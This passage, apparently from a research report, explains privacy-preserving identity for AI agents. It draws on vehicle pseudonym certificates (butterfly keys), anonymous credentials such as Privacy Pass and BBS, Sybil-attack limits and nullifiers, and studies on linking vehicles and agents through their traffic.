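The certificates also travel back through the registration authority, which must not read them. So the car supplies a second caterpillar key, for encryption, and the registration authority expands it in the same way. The certificate authority encrypts each certificate with a different expanded key, because a shared key would let it tell which certificates belong to the same car. It then signs the encrypted packet. Without this signature, a dishonest registration authority could substitute its own encryption key, read the certificate, and encrypt it again for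 the car without anyone noticing.

### What the proofs cover

Brecht and colleagues argued that outsiders can't calculate the private keys. Suppose a program could take *q* butterfly public keys and return one of the matching private keys. To find *a* from *A*, someone could choose *q* random numbers, add each (times *G*) to *A*, and give the results to the program. Subtracting one of the random numbers from the program's answer would give *a* about one time in *q*. The program would thus solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in practice. The argument doesn't cover linking, or an attacker who forges a signature without finding the whole key.

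*Provable Security Analysis of Butterfly Key Mechanism Protocol in IEEE 1609.2.1 Standard* (Boldyreva, Kumar and Sun, 2024) gave the first formal analysis six years later. It defines privacy through a game in which the attacker controls one of the authorities and everything it holds. Two honest cars obtain certificates. A coin flip decides whether the attacker then receives two public keys from the same car or one from each, and the attacker guesses which. Its advantage is 2 × Pr(correct) − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The protocol is private if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage.

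Boldyreva and colleagues proved that, with small changes, the protocol protects privacy against a corrupt registration authority alone, and against a corrupt certificate authority alone if the registration authority shuffles honestly. If both authorities are corrupt and collude, cars have no privacy, but the authorities still can't forge signatures under an honest car's keys, as in the toy example. A corrupt certificate authority can, however, always issue certificates for keys of its own.

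The proofs allow the corrupt authority to break the protocol. *Blockchain-based Trust Management in Security Credential Management System for Vehicular Network* (2025) assumes a weaker, "honest-but-curious" attacker, which compromises an authority but follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what passes through. A registration authority that breaks the protocol and works with two certificate authorities can send all of one car's requests to the first and all of another car's to the second, then later tell the cars apart by who signed their certificates. Boldyreva and colleagues think this attack is unlikely in practice because a carmaker will probably hire a single SCMS provider, with one certificate authority for each registration authority. That would prevent the attack, but the privacy proofs depend on the two authorities being separate, which they aren't if the same company runs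 both.

One of the changes guards against a dishonest certificate authority that chooses the random number *c*(*i*) maliciously. The revised protocol first hashes *c*(*i*) together with the cocoon key, so the result looks random whatever the authority chose. Another change makes the encryption software reject a degenerate value. Boldyreva and colleagues needed these changes only to complete the proofs, and they know of no attack on the protocol without them. They also found that the certificate authority can safely reuse one random value when encrypting many certificates. For a week's 20 certificates, this cuts the slow curve multiplications in the encryption from 40 to 21.

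These results apply only to keys and certificates, and they assume honest cars and a secure channel to the registration authority. A car that broadcasts an unusual length and width can still be recognised, however many unlinkable keys it uses.

### Twenty certificates a week

An early trial, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, gave each certificate its own five-minute validity period. A car therefore needs 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 certificates a year, and one that rarely connects may need three years' supply, more than 300,000. Brecht and colleagues found the storage prohibitively expensive because memory for cars has to meet automotive standards. More than 95% of the certificates would also expire unused, since Americans commute for less than an hour a day on average.

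The designers instead adapted a European model in which several certificates are valid at the same time. Each car gets at least 20 certificates for each week and stores one to three years' supply. At 20 a week, it needs 1,040 a year, about a hundredth of the earlier number. The issuers keep producing certificates without a new request and stop if the car has not collected any for a long time.

This saving reduces privacy. A car that changes certificates every five minutes gets through all 20 in 100 minutes of driving. If its owner drives an hour a day, the car uses each certificate about four times a week, and an eavesdropper can link those uses to one another. The repeated certificates don't link one week's driving to the next, because the car moves to a new set each week. Having 20 valid certificates at once also lets a single compromised car pose as 20 cars.

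*Comparative evaluation of pseudonym-based anonymisation techniques for connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) warns that changing certificates frequently adds overhead and can create "ghost vehicles", where other cars mistake one vehicle for several, which is dangerous in a collision-warning system.

Even with the reduced number of certificates per vehicle, the United States would need almost 309 billion a year, according to Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026), which multiplies 1,040 certificates by about 297 million registered vehicles. That is close to the 300 billion that the SCMS designers planned for. The largest existing PKI that Brecht and colleagues could find, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion a year.

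### Keys that resist quantum computers

Butterfly keys only work with signature schemes in which adding a value to a public key has a matching effect on the private key. The new quantum-resistant standards don't support this simple addition, so engineers can't just substitute one of them for the elliptic-curve scheme. Brecht and colleagues already noted that this part of the SCMS would need a redesign.

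A forged signature is of little use once the certificate has expired, but privacy could still be broken years later. The registration authority handles every encrypted certificate on its way to a car. If it kept copies, a future quantum computer could decrypt them and reveal which certificates had belonged to the same car.

In *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System*, Chen, Hwang and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement for butterfly keys that needs no special arithmetic. The car generates an ordinary key pair and encrypts the public key for the certificate authority. The registration authority checks the car's enrolment certificate and forwards the encrypted key, which it can't read. The certificate authority decrypts the key, signs a certificate for it and encrypts the reply. This works with any signature scheme, but it appears to give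 up the main benefit of butterfly keys, because the car again has to create and upload a key for every certificate.

Message size is another obstacle. Vehicle radio packets have a default limit of 1,400 bytes, and a signature under ML-DSA-44, one of the new standards, is about 2,420 bytes. Chen and colleagues therefore combine a 666-byte quantum-resistant signature from the certificate authority with a 33-byte elliptic-curve key for the car. A quantum computer could still break the car's key, so they shorten the certificate's life. If breaking a key took a week, a one-day certificate would expire before the key was broken.

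Other researchers want to keep the two-stage expansion. *Multivariate Cryptography-Based Anonymous Certificate Scheme* (2026) replaces the two additions with random invertible matrices, and each authority applies one. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Key Expansion Method and Anonymous Certificate Scheme Based on NTRU* (2026) builds a key expansion on a different quantum-resistant system. The elliptic-curve version is still spreading. Chen and colleagues report that the European standard for certificate requests has adopted butterfly keys from the American standard.

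### Split issuance for agents

No published design seems to apply the vehicle system's split issuance to AI agents, and most current proposals give each agent a lasting name:

- *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), an earlier description of the naming system, has both a registration authority and a certificate authority, as the SCMS does. But the resulting certificate binds the agent's key to its verified name.
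- In *InterSAGE* (2026), a single global registry signs an identity card for each agent, with an identifier derived from its developer, its code and the setting in which it runs.
- Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, puts information about the owner into the certificate itself.

A lasting name suits a hotel's booking agent better than a traveller's agent. What follows therefore extrapolates from the vehicle system, which nobody has tested with agents.

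The roles carry over to AI agents fairly easily. A bank or digital wallet provider could check the traveller's identity once and give her an enrolment credential. (Chan and colleagues list digital wallets and single sign-on among the existing systems that identity binding for agents might build on.) A relay would hide her agent's network address. One organisation would check enrolment credentials and shuffle requests, and another would sign certificates. The enrolment credential should probably belong to the traveller rather than the agent, since she could start a thousand agents in an afternoon.

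The traveller's agent can use the simpler method of Chen and colleagues instead of butterfly keys. Butterfly keys exist because cars have small processors and poor connections, but a computer that can run an agent can generate 40 key pairs almost instantly. The agent encrypts 40 public keys for the certificate authority and sends them through the relay to the registration authority, with a signature from the traveller's enrolment key. The registration authority checks and removes the signature, then shuffles the 40 requests with those of other agents. The certificate authority signs the 40 certificates without learning that they belong together.

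An agent also doesn't need to store years' worth of certificates, because it can collect new ones every day. Requesting each certificate at the moment of use would create a new way to link them. If the registration authority sees a request from the traveller at 10:02 and a hotel receives a brand-new certificate at 10:03, the two could compare times and connect the certificate to the traveller. Shuffling also has to wait until enough requests have arrived. An agent should therefore collect tomorrow's certificates today, and all certificates for that day should carry the same start and end times.

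A service with few users would offer little protection. If 250 agents each request 40 certificates, the service shuffles 10,000 requests together, and two certificates picked at random have about a 1 in 256 chance of belonging to the same agent. If only five agents use the service that day, the chance is about one in five. The first customers would therefore get the least privacy, unless the service waited longer before shuffling or added dummy requests.

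If the scheme succeeded and 100 million agents each dealt with ten new counterparties a day, they would use 365 billion certificates a year, more than the SCMS designers planned for. Computers could probably handle this load, since it is about 11,600 certificates a second and the work divides easily among machines.

Agents also need to change names on a different schedule. A car broadcasts to everyone nearby, so it changes certificates over time. The traveller's agent talks to one hotel at a time, and she wants that hotel to connect her booking on Monday with her cancellation on Thursday. It makes more sense for the agent to use a separate certificate for each hotel and keep it until the stay is over. Each hotel could then recognise her, but hotels couldn't link her bookings by comparing certificates. A certificate with a short validity period may expire before the stay ends, so the agent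 would need to prove to the hotel that a new certificate replaces the old one. It could do this by signing the new key with the old private key, as long as only that hotel sees the signature.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that current decentralised identity systems suit long-running agents poorly because they rely on credentials that expire quickly. An agent could collect new ones automatically each day, but if the issuer went offline in the middle of a month-long negotiation, the other parties would stop accepting the agent. *AI Identity* describes the other extreme, agents that exist only for a single tool call. They may finish before any shuffle is complete, so they would have to use certificates that the traveller's wallet had collected in advance.

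The contents of the certificates are a more serious problem. Shuffling works for cars because nearly all of them request permission to send the same safety messages. If the traveller's 40 certificates each carried the permission "may book a step-free room in Lisbon, 3 to 8 May, up to €140 a night", the certificate authority could tell that they belonged together, and so could any two hotels that compared them. To avoid this, certificates would have to use a few broad classes, such as "may make travel bookings up to €1,000". The hotel would then have to learn the details from the request and would have weaker proof that the traveller authorised them. Attaching her signed delegation credential would restore the proof, but it would also make her bookings linkable again, because her public key is the same each time.

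The largest gap is at the device end. In the SCMS, only the car has the full list of its own certificates. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer also has the agent's full list, however carefully the issuers divide their knowledge. To protect the traveller from the developer too, the agent would have to run on her own device or on hardware that its operator can't inspect.

Someone would also have to run the separate organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. It compares what is needed to Let's Encrypt, the free certificate service that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal, and says no single party has the standing or the funding model to build an equivalent for agents. Split issuance would need at least two such issuers and a relay, all independent enough that hotels trust their certificates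 and travellers trust them not to share information with one another. The Chinese system that divides its records between two government agencies solves the funding problem, but both agencies answer to the same state.

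## Anonymous credentials and limits on identities

One anonymous credential replaces the traveller's stock of pseudonym certificates. Her agent sends each hotel a fresh proof that it holds a valid credential, without ever showing the credential itself, and the hotels can't match the proofs to one another.

As with fresh certificates, the price is that one visitor can pretend to be many.

### Group signatures

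In a group signature scheme, many signers share one public key. A bank could set up a group for its customers' agents:

1. **Join.** The agent shows the bank that it acts for a customer and receives its own signing key.
2. **Sign.** The agent signs a request to a hotel with that key.
3. **Verify.** The hotel checks the signature with the group's public key. It learns that some member signed, but not which one.
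4. **Open.** Whoever holds a special opening key can work out which member made a signature.

Without the opening key, nobody can link two signatures by the same member, even on identical messages. The holder of the opening key can trace a fraudster, but can also identify the signer of every past message.

If cars signed this way, they wouldn't need a constant supply of new certificates, but the SCMS designers concluded that group signatures didn't meet the requirements of vehicle communication. One obstacle was speed. According to *SECMACE* (2017), a design for a vehicle certificate system, signing with one group scheme takes about 67 times as long as with an ordinary elliptic-curve signature, and checking about 11 times as long. A car near 100 others receives up to 1,000 messages a second. If an ordinary check takes half a millisecond, checking them all uses half of one processor's time,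 while group signatures would need six processors.

In a compromise design, a car uses its group key only to sign its own short-lived certificates, and signs its messages with ordinary signatures. Other cars then check the slower group signature only once per certificate. This saves less time the more often a car changes certificates, and *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) argues that a car should ideally use each pseudonym for just one message. The US road-safety regulator considered a design of this kind alongside the SCMS. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *NHTSA and DOT Propose Rule Mandating Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication on Light Vehicles* (2017) quotes the regulator's view that group-based signatures were still evolving and much less mature.

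Few of these obstacles apply to agents. A web request can hold a much larger proof than a vehicle radio packet. A hotel's server checks only a few signatures per booking, and an agent's language model usually takes far longer to write a request than software takes to sign it. Cars must also check signatures without contacting anyone, whereas an agent can usually reach its issuer. The complaint about immaturity still partly applies, because several schemes that engineers now propose for agents exist only as early drafts.

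### Proving facts from a hidden credential

*Anonymous credentials* (2025), by the web security company Cloudflare, traces the idea of an anonymous credential to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985. In the early 2000s, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed practical signature schemes for such credentials. These schemes rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

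A simple zero-knowledge proof shows that an agent knows the private key *a* behind a public key *A* = *aG*:

1. The agent picks a random number *k* and sends *R* = *kG*.
2. The hotel replies with a random number *e*.
3. The agent sends *z* = *k* + *ea*.
4. The hotel checks that *zG* = *R* + *eA*.

In arithmetic modulo 101, with *a* = 17, *k* = 25 and *e* = 4, the agent sends *z* = 25 + 4 × 17 = 93. The hotel finds that 93*G* equals 25*G* plus four times 17*G*. An impostor who doesn't know *a* can prepare a correct answer for only one value of *e*, and with real key sizes the chance of guessing that value is negligible. The random *k* masks *a*, so the answer reveals nothing about it.

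The public key *A* would still link the agent's visits. An anonymous credential therefore applies the same technique to the issuer's signature. The agent disguises the signature with new random numbers each time and proves that the original is valid.

It can also choose which signed facts to show, which is called selective disclosure. The traveller's credential might contain her name, employer, spending limit and an expiry date. Her agent could show her employer to a hotel that offers a company rate and hide everything else. This solves a problem with pseudonym certificates, which are easy to match to one another when they contain detailed permissions. But a revealed fact can still identify her, for example if her employer has only one person in Lisbon that week.

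The agent can also prove that her spending limit covers the €700 bill, without revealing the limit, by proving that the limit minus 700 isn't negative. Cloudflare explains the method with a hidden balance of 12, or 1100 in binary. The holder proves that four hidden digits, each 0 or 1, give 8 + 4 + 0 + 0. A negative number fails this test because modular arithmetic turns it into a large positive one. Modulo 101, for instance, −1 becomes 100, which doesn't fit into four binary digits.

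BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, are the best-known current scheme for selective disclosure. Cloudflare reports that a specification is going through the IETF. But an issuer has to adopt the scheme before anyone can use it, and banks and governments already sign credentials with ordinary signature schemes.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) avoids this by using Longfellow, a general-purpose proof system. The issuer signs an ordinary credential, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that it has one. Such proofs take far more computing power and data than specialised ones, so the draft uses one only when an agent first contacts a site. The site then gives the agent a credential that takes less computing power and data to use on later visits.

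### A blinded token, step by step

Privacy Pass, the most widely used family of anonymous credentials, omits selective disclosure to keep the design simple. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Apple now uses it to admit customers to its private cloud service without linking their activity to their identity.

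The issuer signs a token without seeing it. In a toy version, the issuer's public key is the modulus 55 and the exponent 3, and its private exponent is 27. Cubing a number and then raising the result to the power 27, both modulo 55, gives back the original number.

1. The agent picks a random serial number, 9, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It multiplies 9 by 2³ and gets 72, which is 17 modulo 55. It sends 17 to the issuer.
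3. The issuer checks that the traveller hasn't used up her allowance. It raises 17 to the power 27, gets 8 modulo 55, and sends that back.
4. The agent divides 8 by the blinding factor and gets 4, the issuer's signature on 9.
5. The agent sends the hotel the token, which is the pair (9, 4).
6. The hotel cubes 4 and gets 64, which is 9 modulo 55, so the signature is valid. It then checks that it hasn't seen serial number 9 before, and records it so that nobody can use the token there twice.

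The issuer saw 17 and 8, and the hotel saw 9 and 4. Even if they compare records, they can't connect the two pairs, because a different token with a different blinding factor could also have produced 17. Real tokens use 32 random bytes as the serial number and a number with more than 600 digits in place of 55.

Somebody still has to limit how many tokens each person gets, and Cloudflare suggests that the AI platform do this. The traveller would log in to the platform that runs her agent, and the platform might allow her 100 tokens an hour. If a platform allowed too many, the issuer could stop trusting it. Blocking an attack by its source can also block honest customers, a problem that Cloudflare expects to grow as more traffic comes from a few AI platforms. Limiting each person's tokens would help with this. The tokens don't hide anything from the platform if it can read the agent's messages.

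Each token works only once, and two sites that received the same one could link the visits. Two newer designs get many uses from one credential:

- **Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC)** allow a fixed number of unlinkable uses, and an agent can make several at once.
- **Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT)** contain a hidden balance. At each use, the site checks that the balance is high enough, adjusts it and returns a new credential. The agent has to wait for the new one before it can make another request.

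Cloudflare measured both against two kinds of Privacy Pass token, Blind RSA (the scheme in the example) and VOPRF, a faster kind that only someone with the issuer's secret key can check. The last column adds up issuing and checking:

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check one use | Data the agent sends per use | Server time for 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2.69 ms per token | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes | 2.7 s |
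| VOPRF | 0.10 ms per token, in a batch of 1,000 | 0.06 ms | 96 bytes | 0.16 s |
| ARC | 1.35 ms for 1,000 uses | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes | 0.74 s |
| ACT | 0.25 ms for 1,000 uses | 1.79 ms | 1,867 bytes | 1.8 s |

Cloudflare concludes that tokens require less work from a server overall than the newer credentials do. By its own figures, this is true of VOPRF tokens but not of Blind RSA tokens. The differences hardly matter for a hotel, since one processor could check more than 500 requests a second even with ACT.

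Key management is a bigger obstacle. ARC and ACT currently require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. Cloudflare can arrange this for the websites it serves, but it would be hard for a bank and 40 unrelated hotels. Variants whose credentials anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

ARC's future is also in doubt. According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, an IETF working group adopted ARC in October 2025 on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specified the mathematics, but that draft expired in September 2026 and the group now lists it as dead. Rescorla and Barnes built the April version of their draft on ARC, but replaced ARC in July.

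The main families also differ in what each side learns and in how well they would withstand a quantum computer:

| | What the issuer learns | What the hotel learns | What a quantum computer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature | Who joined, and with the opening key, who signed what | Some member signed | Forge signatures and, in common designs, identify past signers |
| BBS credential | The facts it signed | Only the facts the agent shows | Forge credentials, but not link past uses |
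| Blind RSA token | How many tokens each customer collected | The token is valid and unused | Forge tokens, but not link past uses |

The blinded token keeps past visits private because the records fit every possible token equally well, so extra computing power doesn't help anyone trace those visits. A common group signature, by contrast, contains the signer's identity in encrypted form.

In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) deliberately set a higher standard for privacy than for security. A future quantum computer could expose past activity, as with stored vehicle certificates, whereas forgery would affect only later sessions. Once such a computer exists, issuers would need new schemes, and the known quantum-resistant ones produce much larger proofs.

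### One party posing as many

In *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that gave the attack its name, Douceur defined it as the forging of multiple identities. The paper studied networks in which unfamiliar computers store files for one another. A user might keep copies of a file on three machines for safety, but if one machine poses as all three, a single failure destroys every copy. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for participants, the attack is always possible under realistic conditions.

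The argument covers the two obvious ways to do without an authority. One is to test each newcomer's resources, for example by setting a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. An attacker with 10,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least 10,000 participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass them one after another, so there is no limit on the number of participants it can pass as.

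The other way is to let existing participants vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs *q* participants to vouch for it, a group of *q* cheats can vouch for any number of invented participants. Even one cheat with ordinary resources can gain several identities if participants test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and a requirement of 50 vouchers, for example, the cheat can divide the participants into 20 groups of 50, pass each group's test under a different name, and end up with 20 accepted identities.

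*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, found no general solution. Resource tests were the most common proposal, even though Douceur had shown that they don't prevent the attack in practice. They seem even worse for agents, since one participant may run on a phone and another in a data centre.

The vehicle system has central authorities, but a hacked car can still use its 20 simultaneously valid certificates to pose as 20 slow cars and fake a traffic jam. A car that signed its own certificates with a group key wouldn't be limited to 20, because nobody could tell that the certificates came from the same car. An agent with 40 unlinkable certificates could likewise write 40 reviews of one hotel.

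### Limiting anonymous participants

A hotel can recognise a returning visitor without knowing who it is if the visitor has one pseudonym per context. The traveller's agent calculates a number called a nullifier, for example *N* = *H*(*s*, hotel, month), where *H* is a hash function and *s* is a secret behind the traveller's credential. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it used the right secret. The hotel gets the same *N* from that traveller all month, so it can limit her to one welcome discount that month. Other hotels get different numbers and can't match them. Leaving out the month would give the traveller a permanent pseudonym at each hotel, which she may want if she has to change a booking later.

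Rescorla and Barnes use a nullifier of this kind for AI agents and other bots. An agent can use the same credential at any number of sites, but only once per site in each time window. The site then gives the agent a credential with a usage limit.

In the similar design by Schlesinger and colleagues, which grew out of Mozilla's PACT proposal, the issuer is an "anchor" and the party that controls access is a "moderator". The traveller's bank could be an anchor, and each hotel could be its own moderator:

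1. The bank gives the traveller an endorsement, which is a token showing that the bank trusts her.
2. Her agent contacts a hotel and redeems the endorsement. It proves that one of the anchors on the hotel's list issued it, but not which one.
3. The hotel returns an anonymous credential with a starting balance.
4. The agent presents that credential with each later request. The hotel can raise the balance after good behaviour, lower it after suspicious requests, or refuse to return a credential at all.

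The design hides the anchor because a list of the organisations that vouch for someone can be enough to identify them. The traveller's agent may carry her own credentials, in which case she bears the consequences of its behaviour. The company that runs the agent can instead be the anchor.

Cloudflare has demonstrated a small version of this with the Model Context Protocol. An agent gets a credential from a mock pizzeria that allows three requests, and viewing the menu uses one each time. The server could require a login or a computational puzzle before issuing the credential, though the puzzle would probably be a poor choice, given Douceur's argument.

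The limits are only as good as the anchors. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate the total abuse as *X* × *E*, where *X* is the number of requests an attacker can make before losing a credential and *E* is the number of endorsements the attacker holds. Someone who gets 100 requests from each of five endorsements can make 500. Mozilla therefore wants anchors to rely on something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. But a hotel can't see which anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every newcomer the same starting balance, in practice the one that suits its weakest anchor.

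A dishonest moderator can also use the balance to track a traveller. It could give the traveller a unique starting balance, such as 1,041. On a later visit, it could repeatedly ask whether the balance is above zero, subtracting one each time. When the answer changes to no, the moderator can work out the starting balance and identify the visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues respond that agents should limit how many such questions they answer in one context.

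Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge other weaknesses. If registration takes little money or effort, a bot can get many credentials. Two operators can also evade the limits by each visiting half of the sites and exchanging the results. Their system doesn't support lists of banned bots or audits of a particular bot's behaviour, and they warn that it hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

A cap on requests also does little against an agent that needs only one, as in the fraud alleged in Lisbon, which involved a single booking at a company rate. Selective disclosure is more useful in that case because the hotel can demand proof of employment before it grants the rate.

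Another objection is that a few companies could end up as the anchors. Apple's private tokens, offered since 2022, depend on the manufacturer vouching for the device. Mozilla objects that wide adoption would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few companies. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) quotes a similar test from Cloudflare, that anyone in the world must be able to build their own device and browser and still get access. Both companies have commercial interests here, since Mozilla's browser competes with Apple's and Cloudflare sells protection against bots, but the risk is real. Letting every site choose its anchors helps only if sites don't all choose the same few. Moderators also tend to become concentrated, because a larger one sees more behaviour and can enforce one limit across more sites.

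**Personhood credentials** limit identities by allowing each person only one credential per issuer. The issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one, and the holder then shows each site a different pseudonym. This keeps participants from outnumbering the people with credentials, but it doesn't prove that a human is at the keyboard, because an agent can carry a credential. To detect duplicates, the issuer needs identity documents, biometric data or something similar. This can exclude people who have no documents and creates a sensitive database. Someone with credentials from three issuers can appear as three people at a site that accepts all of them, and people may rent out credentials they don't use.

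Deposits avoid identity checks but favour the rich. A refundable deposit also costs an undetected cheat only the interest on the money. At 5% a year, a €50 deposit costs about 21 cents a month for each fake participant. The deposit deters cheating only if someone can detect it and keep the money. A non-refundable fee works without detection but also charges honest newcomers. Rescorla and Barnes mention a $100 payment as one possible condition for a credential.

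### One person with 100 agents

An antiques dealer might run 100 agents, each watching auctions for a different kind of object. This isn't a Sybil attack, because the dealer isn't trying to deceive anyone about how many people are involved. But if a system counts each agent as a participant, the dealer has 100 times the influence of a rival with one agent. Limiting each person to one agent would fix this, but it would also prevent a reasonable use of agents.

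What a site should count depends on what the limit protects. A rate limit protects a server's capacity, and 1,000 requests put the same load on it whether they come from one agent or 100. The site should therefore give each principal a budget and let the dealer divide it, perhaps ten requests an hour for each agent, with the option to buy more. If the 100 agents collected their own endorsements, they would get 100 budgets. Only one agent could use a single ACT credential at a time, so the dealer's wallet would have to split the balance into smaller credentials.

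A vote should count eligible people or organisations, and running more agents should never add votes. Otherwise the result depends on who can afford to run the most agents. If a marketplace polls its members on a new fee, each member gets one vote, and an agent may only deliver that vote.

The marketplace needs more than one way of counting. It should allow one review per completed purchase, so the dealer may review 100 objects bought in 100 separate sales. In an auction, the number of agents matters less than whether two apparent rivals have the same principal. If one of the dealer's agents sells a clock and another bids up the price, the dealer is cheating the other bidders.

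A nullifier can reveal that two agents in an auction belong to the same dealer without exposing the rest of the dealer's business. Each of the 100 agents would show a number derived from the dealer's secret and the name of the auction. Two of them in the same auction would show the same number, while agents in different auctions would show different ones. An agent that held the secret could leak it, so the secret should stay in the dealer's wallet, which could produce the proofs for the agents.

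The 2026 drafts leave the choice of what to count largely to the anchors. If an anchor gives one endorsement to each phone number, a dealer with five phones counts as five participants. Organisations raise the same problem. A company with 5,000 employees may reasonably need a larger request budget than the dealer, but if every registered company gets its own vote or bidding identity, an attacker can register more companies. A marketplace would have to decide whether 50 subsidiaries with one owner count as one participant, and would need an anchor that checks ownership as well as registration.

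## Linking agents without their credentials

Even if no two hotels could match the certificates or proofs of the traveller's agent, they could still compare everything else it sent them. If that traffic identifies the sender, perfect credentials don't make the agent unlinkable. He and colleagues concede this about the Chinese system. An agent that books one household's appointments reveals whose agent it is, and "no identity architecture can prevent that". In practice, linking then depends on how well an observer can match the remaining traffic, which researchers have studied for much longer in cars than in agents.

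### Following a car through its name changes

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If one pseudonym disappears and a new one appears a second later, 14 metres further along the lane, both almost certainly belong to the same car. Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues automated this reasoning in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010). Their program predicts each car's next position from its last position and speed, then assigns each new message to the car whose prediction fits best. They simulated up to 250 cars in a square kilometre of central Boston for 1,000 seconds and let an attacker hear every message.

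Even when cars changed pseudonym with every message, the program followed the average car for about 800 seconds, or about 700 in dense traffic. Nearly all its mistakes happened at intersections, where paths cross. When cars kept each pseudonym for four seconds or more, tracking was almost perfect. According to *Context-based Pseudonym Changing Scheme for Vehicular Adhoc Networks* (2016), the American standard at the time recommended a change after 120 seconds or one kilometre, whichever came later, and the European standard recommended one every five minutes. Early adopters would have the least privacy, because their paths would seldom cross. When only 10% or 20% of cars had radios, the program followed those cars for more than 900 seconds on average.

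Even an attacker who can't hear everything may be able to track vehicles with a few listening stations. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) reports a real-world test with vehicle radio hardware in which tracking succeeded 40% of the time with two stations and 90% with eight.

Escher, Sontowski and colleagues (2021), in *How well can your car be tracked*, tested the rules for changing pseudonyms that a European policy recommends. A car changes its pseudonym at the start of a journey, again after 800 to 1,500 metres, and a third time after at least another 800 metres plus two to six minutes of driving. Later changes are at least 10 km apart. The rules are meant to split 95% of journeys into three or more segments. In a simulated day of Luxembourg traffic, only about 81% of the 214,315 cars made the three changes this requires.

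The attacker in this study had receivers at some of the city's junctions, each with a range of 100 metres, and tried to link cars that changed pseudonym out of range. Cars that hadn't changed showed the attacker how many vehicles took each route and how long they needed. The table gives the share of the attacker's links that were correct:

| Junctions with a receiver | Using position and time | Also using the car's length and width |
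|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 51% |
| 100 | 8% | 59% |
| 200 | 12% | 71% |

Tracking cars by position and time alone worked badly because a real city has many routes between two junctions, as well as traffic lights and jams. An earlier simulation, which the survey also cites, achieved 90% tracking success with receivers at half the junctions, but it used a much simplified map of Budapest. Tracking improved greatly with the addition of two numbers that each car broadcasts and that never change.

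Escher and colleagues also report that the attacker could follow more than 80% of observed cars from first sighting to last. That figure includes cars that never changed pseudonym while out of range, which the attacker could follow without guessing. Without those cars, the figure is about 70%, still a poor result for the scheme.

### What it costs to lose a tracker

To avoid being tracked from one pseudonym to the next, a car must change pseudonyms when an observer can't tell which new one replaced which old one. The simplest way is a silent period, in which the car stops broadcasting for a few seconds and then resumes under a new pseudonym. This probably works, since tracking in the Boston simulation got much worse once messages were two seconds or more apart. But a car going 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds of silence, without warning anyone.

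A mix zone is an area where many cars change pseudonyms out of an eavesdropper's hearing, so that the eavesdropper can't match the cars that leave to the cars that entered. Busy junctions are the best place for one because paths cross there, but they are also where drivers most need warnings. In a cryptographic mix zone, cars can keep broadcasting warnings because they encrypt their messages with a key that everyone in the zone has, but an eavesdropper who drives through with a valid certificate gets the key too. *Software-Defined Location Privacy Protection for Vehicular Networks* (2020) points out that cars that don't take part weaken the protection considerably, especially in light traffic. If four cars enter and only one changes its pseudonym, an eavesdropper can link the new pseudonym to the one that disappeared.

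Decoy traffic means broadcasting messages from cars that don't exist. With one decoy for every real car, each car would have twice as many messages to receive and check. It would also have to know which messages to ignore, without the eavesdropper finding out. Blurring the reported positions needs no extra messages. In the Boston simulation, a random error of one or two metres made tracking much harder, but an error of two metres can put a car in the wrong lane.

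These drawbacks are hard to avoid because collision warning is a form of tracking. The 2016 paper on context-based changes assumes that every car runs a tracking program on its neighbours, so whatever confuses an eavesdropper may also confuse the car behind. Even an ordinary pseudonym change can create a ghost vehicle, because the old pseudonym stays on the neighbours' maps for a while. A review by the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI (2018), covers mix zones and swapped pseudonyms, as well as rules that block a change in dangerous moments.

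Agents don't have this conflict. A hotel doesn't need to track the traveller's agent to the next hotel, and an agent can stop sending messages for an hour without endangering anyone. The difficulty for agents is that they send much more than a position and a speed.

### What an agent gives away

Many agents work through an ordinary web browser, so a website's operator can see a network address, a connection fingerprint (the encryption settings the browser offers, and their order), and how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to a website they controlled, 30 times each, and trained a classifier to tell them apart from one another and from people. It was right 77% of the time with connection settings alone, 86% with timing, and 100% with behaviour on the page.

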